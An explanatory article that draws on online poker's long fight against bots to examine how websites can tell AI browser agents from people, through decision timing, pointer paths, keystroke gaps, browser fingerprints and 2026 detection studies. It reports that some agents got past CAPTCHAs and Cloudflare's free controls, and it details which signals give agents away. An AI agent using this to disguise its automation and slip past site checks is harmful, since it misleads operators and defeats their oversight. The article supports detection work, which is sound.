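# What online poker's fight against bots teaches about detecting AI agents online

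## Online poker, its bots and the detection problem

In online poker, people play for real money at virtual tables, where a poker site's software deals the cards, collects the bets and pays the winner. The sites want only human players, so since the early 2000s they have had to look for bots, programs that act through an account without a person making the decisions. Operators of websites, markets and surveys now face a similar problem, because AI agents (programs built on a large language model that pursue a task by themselves) can use a browser much as a person does. Poker has the longer record, with over twenty years of detection methods and of bot operators adapting to them.

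### How a hand runs and how the site earns

The usual game is no-limit Texas hold'em. The simulated table in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) has a typical setup, with six players who have 1,000 chips each and two forced bets, a small blind of 5 and a big blind of 10. The software deals each player two private cards, called hole cards. Each player in turn can then fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise by any amount up to their whole stack. Three shared cards follow, then a fourth, then a fifth, with a round of betting after each step. If everyone but one player folds, that player takes the pot without showing their cards. Otherwise the remaining players show their cards and the best five-card hand wins.

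A player sees only their own two hole cards, the shared cards, the stacks, the seating order and the bets so far. The site's servers hold everybody's hole cards, including those of players who folded, and log each action as it happens. The written record of a hand, with every bet and every card shown, is called the hand history. The site can combine this with login times, devices, network addresses, deposits and withdrawals. Some sites also monitor mouse activity. According to Patrickson's *AI Poker Bots*, PokerStars said in 2023 that monitoring clicks had helped it catch fully automated bots. An ordinary website has no comparably complete record of what each participant could and could not see.

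A poker site makes its money from the rake, a share of each pot or entry fee, rather than by betting against its players. At an illustrative rate of 5 percent, the winner of a $40 pot gets $38 and the site gets $2. The players as a group therefore lose money on every raked pot, and anyone who wins regularly depends on other people losing and depositing again.

Bots pay rake and can play all day, so a site that tolerates them earns money from them for a while, but it loses money when the losing players leave. Coding Horror's *The Rise of the PokerBots*, a blog post by the programmer Jeff Atwood, quotes a Wired article reporting that in the early years sites publicly insisted automated play was no big deal while quietly scanning for suspicious accounts and removing them. Atwood argues that suspicion alone is damaging, because a player who has just lost cannot know whether the opponent was better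 or was cheating, and the doubt ruins the game even when the opponent was honest. If he is right, a site has to reassure its customers as well as catch the bots, and these aims can conflict, since announcing a large ban also reveals how many bots were at the tables.

### Four kinds of cheating

A poker bot is a program that plays the hands itself. Patrickson reports that in October 2026, members of the poker forum Two Plus Two named 2,587 accounts on the poker site QQPK that they suspected were bots. QQPK banned 724 accounts in its first sweep.

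With real-time assistance (RTA), a person still clicks every button but follows a chart or a solver, which is software that computes near-optimal poker strategy. ACR Poker dealt with one such case in September 2026 and restated its rule that the player must make every decision. Whether using a solver breaks the rules depends on when it is used, since sites generally let players study with one between sessions.

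Collusion is secret cooperation between accounts that should be competing. WinHoldEm, an early commercial bot, cost $25 for the basic version and $200 for a "team edition" whose card-sharing module let several players communicate during a game. Each partner then knew cards that honest opponents had to guess.

A superuser can see opponents' hole cards. *Superuser Scandal* (Richards, 2026) describes attackers who compromised third-party poker software to view players' screens and allegedly targeted around 30 high-stakes players. One alleged target, the Spanish professional Ignacio Moron, said an account named "Paul Gregg" took $60,000 from him in 15 minutes. In the late 2000s, superusers cheated players at Absolute Poker and Ultimate Bet out of millions.

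The categories overlap, as WinHoldEm's team edition shows, but a perfect test for human presence would stop only the bots. A player who follows a solver, two friends who share their cards and a superuser can all be humans playing by hand, and they would pass the test.

### How weak play stopped being a sign of a bot

The first commercial bots were beatable. Early research programs, such as Loki in 1998, followed rules written by hand. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) explains that such programs could improve only so far because fixed rules cannot express the conditional strategies that no-limit poker requires. A player who met a rigid, mediocre opponent had at least some reason to suspect software.

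That reason gradually disappeared over about a decade. In 2008 Polaris, a program from the University of Alberta, beat a team of professionals in Las Vegas at limit hold'em, the variant with fixed bet sizes. Strong programs also appeared outside universities. In the 2010 Computer Poker Competition, PULPO, a program entered by an individual from Britain, finished ahead of the Alberta group's entry in one of the two-player limit rankings (University of Alberta, 2010). *Poker AI* (Pinheiro, 2026) recounts that a later program, Cepheus, essentially solved two-player limit hold'em.

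AI reached superhuman play in two-player no-limit poker in 2017, when Carnegie Mellon University's Libratus won $1,766,250 in chips from four professionals. Its computations took over 15 million core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core running for one hour). In 2019, Pluribus extended superhuman play to tables with several players, which is the game most people play online.

Language models came late to poker and have played it badly. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models, each over 5,000 two-player hands against GTO Wizard AI, a superhuman poker program. It measured results in big blinds won or lost per 100 hands, adjusted for luck. On this measure, a strong professional wins about 5 against ordinary opponents.

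| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI (big blinds per 100 hands) |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 |
| A program that folds whenever it can | −64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 |
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | −16 |

GPT-4 would have done better by folding every hand. Even GPT-5.3 misread about 2 percent of its own hands, mostly by confusing cards of the same suit with cards of different suits.

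Two months later, Li and colleagues cut the losses much further without any training. They gave the models written advice from expert players and used a program to pick out the passages relevant to each decision. With this help, GPT-5.5 lost 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands to the same opponent, compared with 13.2 without it. Slumbot, the specialised program that won the last annual computer poker championship in 2018, had lost 19.4. These figures don't measure win rates against people, and a program that loses to a near-perfect opponent could still profit against weak players.

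*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has since ranked 28 models, including newer ones, at two-player no-limit hold'em, and placed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first. The ranking compares the models only with one another, so it doesn't directly measure how well they would play against a professional.

Large language models are still slow and expensive to use at a real poker table. GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands in the GTO Wizard test took 636 hours and cost $1,915, which is over seven minutes and 38 cents a hand. A strong professional at a table with a $2 big blind earns about ten cents a hand. But a model can instead write a program that plays for it. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had language models write the code for poker bots, which then played each other in six-player tournaments. A model can also consult a solver while it plays. *How Far Are LLMs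 from Professional Poker Players?* reports that models which lose to traditional poker algorithms on their own reach state-of-the-art play with a solver.

The models also don't share a playing style that a site could search for. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran 900,000 two-player hands between ten models. The share of hands in which a model voluntarily put money in the pot (VPIP) ranged from 55 percent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to 96 percent for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 won the most, while GPT-5 mini, at 90 percent, lost the most by a wide margin. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, a test of 17 models at a ten-seat table, models with very different styles finished near the top.

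Human players have also come to play more like bots. Noam Brown, who built Libratus with Tuomas Sandholm, says in an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that professionals now all train with bots. A human who plays like a solver may have studied one, and a bot may play terribly or better than any human. Skill alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a player is a bot. Sites have to look at finer features of the play, or at something other than the play.

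### From poker bots to AI agents

Patrickson divides a poker bot's work into reading the table, deciding what to do and clicking. An AI agent does the same with a web page. But developers build a poker bot for one game and one screen, while an agent takes an instruction in ordinary language and works out the steps on whatever site it finds. People can ask an agent to compare prices, fill in a form, answer a survey or place an order. An agent with access to a trading account can read the news, watch prices and trade.

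AI agents have become fairly good at using computers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, at about 40 minutes a task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes. OpenAI also reports that Astra, with updated software around it, finishes tasks on the web benchmark Mind2Web 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Forty minutes is slow for many errands, but the user can do something else in the meantime and run several agents at once.

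### What a detector does

A detector turns observations *x* about an account or a visit into a score *s*(*x*), a number that should be higher for software than for people. It flags the account or visit when the score reaches a threshold *t*, that is, when *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*. Two rates describe how well the detector works.

- The detection rate is the share of bots that the detector flags, or P(*s*(*x*) ≥ *t* | bot).
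- The false positive rate is the share of real people that it wrongly flags, or P(*s*(*x*) ≥ *t* | human).

Lowering *t* cannot reduce either rate, because every account above the old threshold is also above the new one. In an invented example, a detector with a threshold of 90 flags 40 percent of bots and 0.1 percent of people, and with a threshold of 70 it flags 80 percent of bots and 2 percent of people. The operator catches twice as many bots but accuses twenty times as many innocent customers. Moving the threshold only trades missed bots for false accusations. To reduce both, the operator needs to observe something that differs more between people and bots.

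*GGPoker Bans HUDs, Adds Security Measures for Players* (Mitchell, 2026) lists anomaly detection and screenshot blocking among the features GGPoker introduced in October. One check, as Patrickson describes it, picks out players who choose correctly "far too often" given their opponents' hidden cards. The score is how often a player's decisions fit those cards, and "far too often" is the threshold. A lower threshold would catch a superuser, who can see the hidden cards, sooner, but it would also flag more honest players who guess well by luck for a few hundred hands.

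The third number, the base rate, is the share of all accounts or visits that are automated, and it does not depend on the detector. It largely determines how many of the flags are correct, but the operator can usually only estimate it. The QQPK case illustrates why. Even if all 724 banned accounts were on the players' list, at least 1,863 listed accounts were not banned in the first sweep. They may belong to people the forum wrongly accused, or to bots that the site missed or could not prove were bots. Outsiders cannot tell which, and QQPK may not know either.

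### Three questions that a flag does not settle

Even a correct flag answers only one question, whether software is acting. Who is responsible for the software is another matter, and so is whether anyone is breaking a rule. The answers come apart in quite ordinary cases:

| Case | Is software acting? | Who is responsible? | Is it breaking a rule? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A bot plays on a poker site | Yes | The account's owner, or a bot farm that runs many accounts together | Yes |
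| A player follows a solver during a hand | No, it only advises | The player | Yes |
| A player studies with a solver after the session | No | The player | Generally not |
| An AI agent buys a train ticket for its user | Yes | The user | It depends on the seller's terms |
| A hired person fills in one survey under ten names | No | The person and whoever pays | Yes, if the survey allows one entry each |

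Poker sites can often treat the first and third questions as one, because they forbid bots outright. WPT Global's rules, for instance, prohibit "robots or any other external player assistance" programs. Rules about lesser tools vary and change. According to *GGPoker's Dec. 1 third-party tool ban arrives* (Miller, 2026), GGPoker's ban on all third-party poker software, with automated warnings inside its own program, was set to start on December 1, 2026. The ban covers displays that show statistics about opponents during play, which break no rule at a site that permits them.

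A site can ban an account for having an unfair advantage without knowing exactly how the player got it. One poker site banned the "Paul Gregg" account and confiscated $100,000 because the account plainly had more information than the other players. The site's ambassador, Patrick Leonard, said "we didn't know exactly what he was doing".

Detecting automation settles much less on the wider web than in online poker. An AI agent on a shop's website may be buying up stock for a scalper or filling in a form for a customer who would rather not do it, and its behaviour on the page may look the same in both cases. To treat the two differently, the shop has to know whom the agent works for, which automation detectors were not built to find out.

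## Timing, mouse movement and software checks at the poker table

A poker client, the program a player installs to reach the tables, can record much more than bets. It can time each decision from the moment the buttons appear, and log where each click lands and the path the pointer took to get there. It can also log how long a session lasts and check which other programs are running on the computer. None of these measurements depends on how well an account plays. Each can be used to test for bots, but honest players can fail any of these tests.

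| What the client records | What looks automated | An honest player who looks the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to act | Near-constant delays, or delays unrelated to the difficulty of the decision | Someone at many tables who reaches some decisions late |
| Click positions | Clicks on the same point every time | Someone whose multi-table tool places the clicks |
| Pointer path | Jumps, or perfectly straight lines | Someone who acts with keyboard shortcuts |
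| Session length | Very long hours, day after day | A professional with a heavy schedule |
| Other programs | A known bot or scripting tool | Someone who uses the scripting tool for other work |

### Comparing decision times

A bot with no instruction to wait acts almost as soon as its turn comes, so a site can catch the crudest programs by their average time to act. If the developer adds a fixed pause, the average may look human, but the times barely vary, and the site can catch the bot by measuring their spread. Random pauses can make the spread look human too. The site then has to check whether the longer pauses come when a person would take longer. Most people fold a hopeless hand at once and take longer over a large bet on the last card.

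To run that comparison, a site needs a rule for which decisions are hard. It could use a solver to estimate what each option is worth and call a decision hard when the best two are nearly equal. Here is an invented example with eight decisions each for two players:

| Player | Four easy decisions (seconds) | Four hard decisions (seconds) | Mean of all eight | Standard deviation | Hard mean minus easy mean |
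| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 5, 7, 8, 12 | 5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| B | 2, 3, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 5, 12 | 5 | 3.5 | 0 |

The two players have the same eight times in a different order, so the mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) do not distinguish them, even though only A slows down for hard decisions.

Eight decisions are far too few to act on, though. With *n* decisions of each kind and a standard deviation of *s*, the standard error of the gap is about *s* × √(2/*n*). For *n* = 4 that is 2.5 seconds, so a person who usually slows down by three or four seconds could easily show no gap. For *n* = 400 it falls to a quarter of a second.

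The site also has to know how honest players' gaps are distributed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they average 4 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5. If B's gap is still zero after 800 decisions, B is 2.7 standard deviations below average. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about 0.4 percent of honest players are at least that far below, or around 400 people on a site with 100,000. The reference group also has to match the player, because someone at twelve tables may take eight seconds over an easy fold but spend seven of those seconds on other tables.

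### Error rates from poker and other games

Poker sites publish few figures on how well their tests work. In 2018, PokerStars told Pennsylvania regulators that its own systems detect 88.96 percent of "all bots", according to Card Player's *PokerStars To Pennsylvania*. Nobody can count the bots that a site never finds, so the figure probably means that the systems flagged about 89 percent of the bots the company eventually confirmed. It comes without a false positive rate, so it doesn't show how many people the systems wrongly flagged.

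A claim by the poker software supplier EvenBet is even harder to interpret. SBC News' *EvenBet Gaming reinforces hunt for AI threats in poker games* (2024) quotes the company as saying it can "pinpoint potential bots with up to 99% precision", using signals that include session duration. Precision normally means the share of flags that are correct. That share depends on how common bots are on each site, so a supplier cannot promise every customer the same figure.

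Researchers have published more measurements of timing tests in other online games. *Identifying MMORPG Bots* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2009) analysed 206 hours of network traffic from four people and two bot programs playing Ragnarok Online, a role-playing game. One test measured the time between a message from the game's server and the player's next command. Bots either replied almost instantly or followed a timer, and one program sent most of its commands at intervals that were multiples of a sixteenth of a second. People's intervals varied much more smoothly.

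Another test measured burstiness, or how unevenly the commands arrive over longer stretches. People play in bursts with pauses between them. A bot repeats a cycle of instructions, and its traffic is smoothest over periods about as long as that cycle.

Chen and colleagues combined the two tests in two ways:

- When both tests had to agree before the detector flagged anyone, it made no false accusations and classified 90 percent of the traffic samples correctly. Each sample contained 10,000 packets, the small units in which data crosses a network.
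- When either test was enough, the detector missed fewer than 1 percent of the bot samples and classified 95 percent of all samples correctly, with only 2,000 packets in each.

The absence of false accusations is limited evidence, because only about 20 of the 206 hours came from people. Their traffic fills at most about 50 samples of 10,000 packets. A detector that wrongly flags 6 percent of human samples would still make no mistakes on 50 independent samples about one time in twenty. These samples were also not independent, since they came from only four people.

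The researchers also simulated how bot developers might respond. Simple random delays weakened the reply-time test but not the burstiness test. Delays that imitated the long idle spells of human play also got past the burstiness test, but the bot then took about four times as long to do the same work. A Ragnarok bot earns more by acting faster, but a poker bot has to wait for its opponents anyway, so human-like delays would probably hurt it much less.

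*Bot Detection in Rhythm Games*, by Lin, Ho and Chen, studies a harder case, the game Dancing Online. Players press arrow keys in time with music, so a detector can use little except whether each key was correct and how far off the beat it was pressed. The researchers collected 466 samples from 11 hired players and 172 from a popular bot, which has a setting that adds timing errors so that its scores do not look suspiciously good.

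Those errors revealed the bot because they were close to independent random noise, whereas a person who presses too early tends to press early the next few times too. Lin and colleagues measured this with the Hurst index, which is 0.5 when past errors have no bearing on later ones and higher when errors persist. People averaged 0.601 and the bot 0.463. A randomly chosen human sample would have a higher index than a randomly chosen bot sample about 92 percent of the time. That is good for a single measurement, but a site that banned accounts based on it alone would ban many humans.

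This study gives less support to comparing easy and hard decisions. Lin and colleagues write that the bot behaved roughly the same at every difficulty level, while people's errors became more random on the easiest and hardest songs. But the bot's average index varied slightly more across the four levels, from 0.454 to 0.507, than people's did, from 0.567 to 0.613. Looking at the order of the errors did work. A poker site could try the same with a player's delays, but poker has no beat to measure them against, so the site would first have to estimate how long each decision should take.

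### Clicks and pointer paths

A person who clicks "fold" five hundred times scatters the clicks unevenly over the button, while a crude bot hits the same point every time. The pointer's path between clicks is more informative. One simple measure is the straight-line distance between two clicks divided by the distance the pointer travelled. If the clicks are 400 pixels apart and the pointer travelled 450, the ratio is 0.89. A bot that moves the pointer in a perfect line scores 1, and one that makes it jump leaves no path. A poker site can also check the pointer's speed, since people usually slow down as they near a target.

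Like decision times, these measures need a human baseline, and it has to come from the same kind of device. A touchscreen has no pointer path to compare.

PokerStars evidently found such data useful by 2023, when it made the remark about clicks that Patrickson reports. Fifteen years earlier, a developer whose bot had played on the site for many months concluded that PokerStars hardly looked at such data.

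### Matt Mazur's bot

That developer was Matt Mazur, a programmer and poker player. In *The Last Day I Played Online Poker*, Mazur (2009) recounts how PokerStars suspended his account on October 2, 2008, after a bot he called EVe had used it for months to play short one-on-one tournaments. He had worked on bots for nearly two years by then, spending the first year on a different type of game. He said EVe made decisions roughly as well as an intermediate player, and the bot made a modest profit.

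PokerStars closed the account and seized the balance to compensate other players. Mazur published his subsequent emails with the security team in *Improving PokerStars's Bot Detection Techniques*. He offered the team his tools, code and ideas for catching bots. The head of the team was willing to look at them but warned that this was "a one-way street", and that PokerStars would not share any details of how it detected bots. Mazur sent a long list of guesses anyway. Eight months after the ban, he had not received a substantive reply.

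Some of the behavior Mazur admitted to looks like an obvious sign of a bot. One day the program that played the hands crashed while he was out, but a second program kept entering tournaments, so the account sat out more than 20 games in a row without making a decision. Mazur expected a suspension, but none came. At another stage the bot played about 800 games at the same $6.25 entry fee, where he thought most people would have tried a higher stake now and then. He remembered only one or two CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to check for a person.

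Mazur's best guess was that the bot gave itself away by playing too much, though he told a reader who asked that he had no proof. It played 40 to 50 tournaments a day, while he had usually played 10 to 15 himself, and he estimated that this put the account in the top 1 percent. His theory in a later post, *Burning Bridges and Getting Banned From Full Tilt Poker*, is that the volume made security suspicious and a review of the account then exposed the bot. That is plausible, because counting games is easy and a site can reserve closer study for its most active accounts.

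Mazur was more confident that PokerStars did not use mouse movement, because he had ignored it for 23 months and "didn't get busted". But he wrote this in a Q&A about a bot that PokerStars had caught. The company may have had the pointer data all along and looked at it only in the final review. The quiet after the 20 missed games does not show that nobody noticed them either, since a security team may let an account run while it gathers evidence. Mazur could learn from the ban only that PokerStars had enough evidence by then. Neither he nor readers of his account can tell which test caught the bot, so a developer in his position would not know which habit to change.

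Mazur still rated PokerStars' security as the best in the industry and doubted that any single method could determine whether an account was a bot. His main advice was to study the path and speed of the pointer between clicks. His own bot rarely clicked on anything other than the betting buttons, and he also suggested checking whether a player ever clicked on other things, such as the record of the last hand or the notes on an opponent.

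### Software scans and permitted tools

Timing and pointer tests measure how a person or bot operates the client. A bot's developer can change this behavior without changing the part of the program that plays poker. A scan of the computer looks for the bot software itself. This is an old idea. Coding Horror noted that some sites were already searching players' computers for WinHoldEm, the early commercial bot with the card-sharing module.

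A scan works best against software that many people buy. Even then, as Coding Horror also noted, an operator can move the bot to a second computer that the client cannot scan. A scan for known names would have missed Mazur's bot because he wrote every program himself. Other games had a similar problem. Chen and colleagues point out that anti-cheating software works only on the computer where it is installed, and the bots they studied connected directly to the game's server without the official client.

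Scans also turn up tools that honest players use. Many regulars play several tables at once and use software to keep up. One such tool, Jurojin, combines table management, keyboard shortcuts and bet-sizing buttons (Sofen, 2026, *Third-Party Software Company Impacted By Online Poker Cyber Attack Issues Statement*). A shortcut can produce the same bet at the same speed every time, with no pointer movement before it. PokerStars permitted many such scripts in Mazur's day, so he warned the security team that odd input alone was not a sure sign of a bot. A site that allows these tools has to accept some mechanical-looking play or keep accusing its busiest customers of being bots.

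USPoker's *GGPoker sets Dec. 1 for ban on PokerTracker 4, Hand2Note* (2026) lists ten programs forbidden under GGPoker's December ban. They include Jurojin, several trackers that store hand histories, and AutoHotkey, a general scripting tool that people also use outside poker. GGPoker's client checks for these programs and will not run while one is open. Players who ignore its warnings risk a suspension or a permanent ban. The immediate reason for the ban was the superuser attacks, which had run through Jurojin and another program on the list, rather than bots.

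The ban could still make bots easier to spot. GGPoker said it would gradually improve its own multi-table features from October 23 to replace what players were losing. The client can log when a player uses its built-in shortcuts, which gives an innocent explanation for a fast, regular bet and makes a similar bet without that record more suspicious. The ban mostly burdens people who are not cheating at GGPoker. According to USPoker, many of the listed programs were already prohibited at GGPoker's tables, so the ban most affects players who run a tracker for another site on the same computer. They now have to close it before they open GGPoker.

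## Telling AI agents from people by their behaviour on websites

A website cannot scan a visitor's computer for bot software, but a script on its pages can record much of what a poker client records, including key presses, clicks, scrolling and the pointer's path. The script can also read technical details of the visitor's browser. In 2026, five research groups tried to identify AI agents from such data.

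In *FP-Agent* (2026), Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria recorded seven agents and 56 students booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum on a test website. In *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), Kang, Jeong and colleagues had six agents, 30 people and three web crawlers (programs that follow links and download pages) visit a test site with deliberate oddities, such as a button that appears only while the pointer is over a panel. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) covers only the visitor's network address, connection and browser, not behaviour.

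*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) aims to find the fewest behavioural measurements needed to detect an agent. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) includes no human visitors. It assumes that the visitor is an agent and tries to identify which of 14 language models is driving it.

| Study | Automated visitors | Human visitors | Data |
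| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | Seven agents, 1,000 sessions each | 56 undergraduates on their own computers, 546 sessions | Browser fingerprint, behaviour |
| Kang and colleagues | Six agents and three crawlers, 30 runs each | 30 people on one laptop | Request timing, connection, request headers, behaviour |
| Fayolle and colleagues | Six agents and six older tools | The researchers, on two Linux computers | Network address, connection, browser fingerprint |
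| Choudhary and colleagues | Claude, 1,025 sessions, and 5,000 simulated bots | Over 14,000 recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs | Behaviour |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 14 models, 1,050 tasks each | None | Behaviour |

All five groups trained classifiers made of many decision trees, each of which sorts sessions by a series of thresholds that it learns from labelled examples. Most of the results are F1 scores. For one class of visitor,

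F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where the precision *P* is the share of the classifier's labels for that class that are correct, and the recall *R* is the share of that class's sessions that it finds. The overall score is an average over the classes, and 1 means no mistakes. It is not a false positive rate, though. Wang and colleagues had eight classes, one for each agent and one for people, and mistaking one agent for another lowers the score just as mistaking a person for an agent does.

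### What a browser fingerprint describes

A browser fingerprint combines properties that a page's script can read, such as the browser version, screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. It works well against simple bots, many of which download pages without running a browser. An AI agent usually drives a real browser, sometimes the user's own. When it uses the user's browser, the fingerprint accurately describes the user's computer, whether the user or the agent is clicking.

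Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's Atlas browser, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and the open-source Browser Use all produced the same fingerprint on the MacBook they used for testing. Their classifier scored 0.82 with 418 fingerprint features and 0.999 with 50 behavioural features.

Even 0.82 probably overstates how well fingerprints separate agents from people. No student shared a fingerprint with an agent, but the students used their own computers, while the agents ran on the researchers' machines or on company servers. A classifier can get such sessions right by learning which computers belonged to the researchers. Wang and colleagues warn that people and agents may share fingerprints in practice. That could happen if a student let Claude for Chrome work on their own laptop.

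Agents that run on a company's servers are easier to recognise. ChatGPT Agent reported 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri, regardless of which operating system it reported. Fayolle and colleagues also found 13 cores, and no other tool in their data had ChatGPT Agent's screen size of 1280 × 960. But these details reflect OpenAI's servers in early 2026, and OpenAI could change them without changing how the agent works.

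The encrypted connection also reveals more about the machine than about the visitor. A browser opens the connection with a message that lists the encryption methods it supports, in order of preference, and different software sends different lists. Kang and colleagues could sort their six agents into two stable groups by this order. They think the order depends on whether the host computer has special hardware for one of the methods.

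The two June studies scored each kind of data separately:

| Data | Kang and colleagues: sessions classified correctly | Kang and colleagues: F1 for people | Fayolle and colleagues: visits classified correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network address | – | – | 60% |
| Request timing | 86% | 0.54 | – |
| Encrypted connection | 77% | 0.97 | 45% |
| Request headers | 82% | 0.95 | – |
| Browser fingerprint | – | – | 93% |
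| Behaviour | 100% | 1.00 | – |
| All of the study's data | 100% | 1.00 | 99% |

All 30 people used the same laptop, so the score of 0.97 for recognising people by their connection may partly reflect recognising the laptop. When Kang and colleagues removed features that could reveal the computer, browser or network, the score fell to 0.84.

Fayolle and colleagues' 93 percent seems to contradict the weak result for fingerprints in *FP-Agent*. Their test was stricter in one respect, because people and local agents used the same two computers, so the classifier could not succeed just by recognising the machine. They also collected more properties, including which permissions the browser grants to websites. But because the human data came from only two computers, a classifier may learn settings that the researchers happened to have.

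A website's existing defences may not stop an agent, even if researchers can recognise it in a study. Wang and colleagues turned on the controls against AI bots in the free plan of Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents finished their tasks. Manus is on Cloudflare's list of bots that identify themselves, so Cloudflare probably didn't need to detect anything. The free controls therefore miss undeclared agents, but this result doesn't cover Cloudflare's paid detection. Fayolle and colleagues tested a wider range of defences, including CAPTCHAs. Two agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past all of them when running Claude Sonnet 4.5.

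### Why typing and pointer events say more

A person filling in a form produces many events that the form doesn't require. Keys go down and up, one key often goes down before the last has come up, and the pointer crosses the page on its way to a button. A program can fill in the form without these events, so unless its developers add them, the page receives text that wasn't typed normally and clicks with no pointer movement before them.

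Wang and colleagues found large differences in how text arrived:

| Visitor | How text arrived |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Agent, Atlas, Comet | Pasted |
| Claude for Chrome | Placed directly in the field, or typed with gaps under 1 millisecond when the instructions asked for typing |
| Manus, Browser Use, Skyvern | Keystrokes with average gaps of about 1, 5 and 10 milliseconds |
| Students | Keystrokes with much longer and more varied gaps, often overlapping |

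Pointer movement separated agents from students just as clearly. None of the seven agents moved the pointer between clicks. Before each click, the page received a single movement event, already at the target. Students produced a continuous stream of movement events, with curves that the classifier could measure. Scrolling separated the two groups less clearly. The agents moved the page in jumps, but ChatGPT Agent scrolled further and for longer on average than the students.

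Some simple counts did not help distinguish agents from people. Backspace and delete made up 7 percent of Manus's keystrokes and 2 percent of Skyvern's, and students pressed them about as often. Manus pressed delete before it started on a field, Skyvern typed whole answers and then deleted them, and the students were presumably correcting mistakes. A detector has to look at when events happen as well as how many there are, as with the two poker players who had the same delays in a different order.

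Behavioural evidence also takes time to collect. Wang and colleagues' behavioural score levelled off after about three minutes, roughly as long as the agents needed to finish a task. With the browser fingerprint added, the score levelled off after about one minute. A site that wants to stop an agent from buying something may therefore have to decide before it has collected its best evidence.

The near-perfect scores also depended on the classifier having seen the same tasks in training. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, its score from behaviour alone fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for flight booking. In some of these errors, the classifier may only have mistaken one agent for another. With browser fingerprints added, the score stayed above 0.93, but the same computers appeared in all three tasks, so the classifier could recognise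 the machines.

A more specific weakness of Kang and colleagues' perfect behavioural score is that the behavioural features include which pages a visitor opened. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last page in every one of their 30 runs, while the people had instructions to complete all seven pages. The classifier could therefore tell those four agents from people without any keystroke data. Visitors to an ordinary shop have no such instructions, so the same difference may not appear there.

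The request-timing result looks more like the poker evidence. Timing identified ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with F1 scores of 0.90 or more, but the score for identifying people was 0.54, the lowest of any class. ChatGPT sent requests in bursts with long pauses between them, and Gemini worked slowly at an even pace. People shared no such pattern. A poker site has the same difficulty if it sets one range of normal delays for all its players.

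### Tool artefacts and traces of reasoning

An agent can leave two kinds of evidence. Tool artefacts, such as a click with no pointer movement before it, come from the software that carries out the agent's decisions. Traces of reasoning, such as a long pause before a difficult choice, come from how the model decides what to do. The distinction matters because a developer can replace the tool and keep the model.

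Choudhary and colleagues expected to find traces of reasoning. According to their "pause-think-act" hypothesis, an agent stops while the model reads the page and plans, then carries out several actions in quick succession. The gaps between its actions should therefore fall into two groups. An invented example would be gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 6.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 7.4 seconds. A person's gaps would vary more continuously, and a scripted bot's would be more uniform. The researchers built four features to capture the pattern:

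- the variance of the gaps
- how clearly the gaps form two groups
- how much of the activity comes in bursts
- the time before the first action

They then started with 17 behavioural features and removed them one at a time. At each step they dropped the feature whose removal hurt accuracy least, provided the classifier still caught every agent. All four pause features were gone by the tenth removal. The last two features left were the number of pointer-movement events per second and the variation in how long the mouse button was held down. With the pointer-event rate alone, the classifier caught only 70 percent of the ordinary agent sessions.

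Both remaining features come from the software that controlled the browser, rather than from the model. The agent in this study was Claude, which used Playwright, a common browser-control program. Playwright sends few pointer events and releases the mouse button almost instantly after each press. A different model, or a simple script with no model, would presumably produce the same features if it used Playwright in the same way.

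This doesn't refute the pause-think-act hypothesis. The tool artefacts already separated the classes perfectly, so the pauses could have dropped out even if they carry information. A direct test would be to train a classifier on the pauses alone, and to compare agents with people doing the same tasks instead of people solving CAPTCHAs.

Choudhary and colleagues also tried all 9,401 sets of up to five features and found four pairs that caught every agent. The most accurate of these used a measure of sudden pointer jumps before clicks instead of the final pair's click-duration feature.

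The same search shows why a detection rate means little on its own. A classifier using only the straightness of the pointer's path caught 100 percent of agents because it labelled every session an agent. The three classes were of equal size, so its precision was 33 percent.

In another experiment, Choudhary and colleagues trained four detectors only on people and simulated bots, then tested them on the Claude sessions. Two neural networks misclassified 39 and 35 percent of the agents as people, a random forest misclassified 30 percent, and the fourth detector caught them all. After retraining with examples of agents as a third class, the classifiers missed none. The researchers call the original gap "architectural", but concede that a two-class detector would have caught the agents if its training data had labelled them as bots.

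Lugoloobi and colleagues provide better evidence that the models themselves leave traces. They ran all 14 models through the same harness, the software that shows a model the page and carries out its actions, so the tool artefacts should have been much the same for every model. Their classifier used 41 features of timing and actions to identify the model, with an average F1 between 0.73 and 0.79 on four sets of tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. It scored 0.96 on one set for Seed-2.0-Lite, the most recognisable model. More capable models were no easier or harder to recognise.

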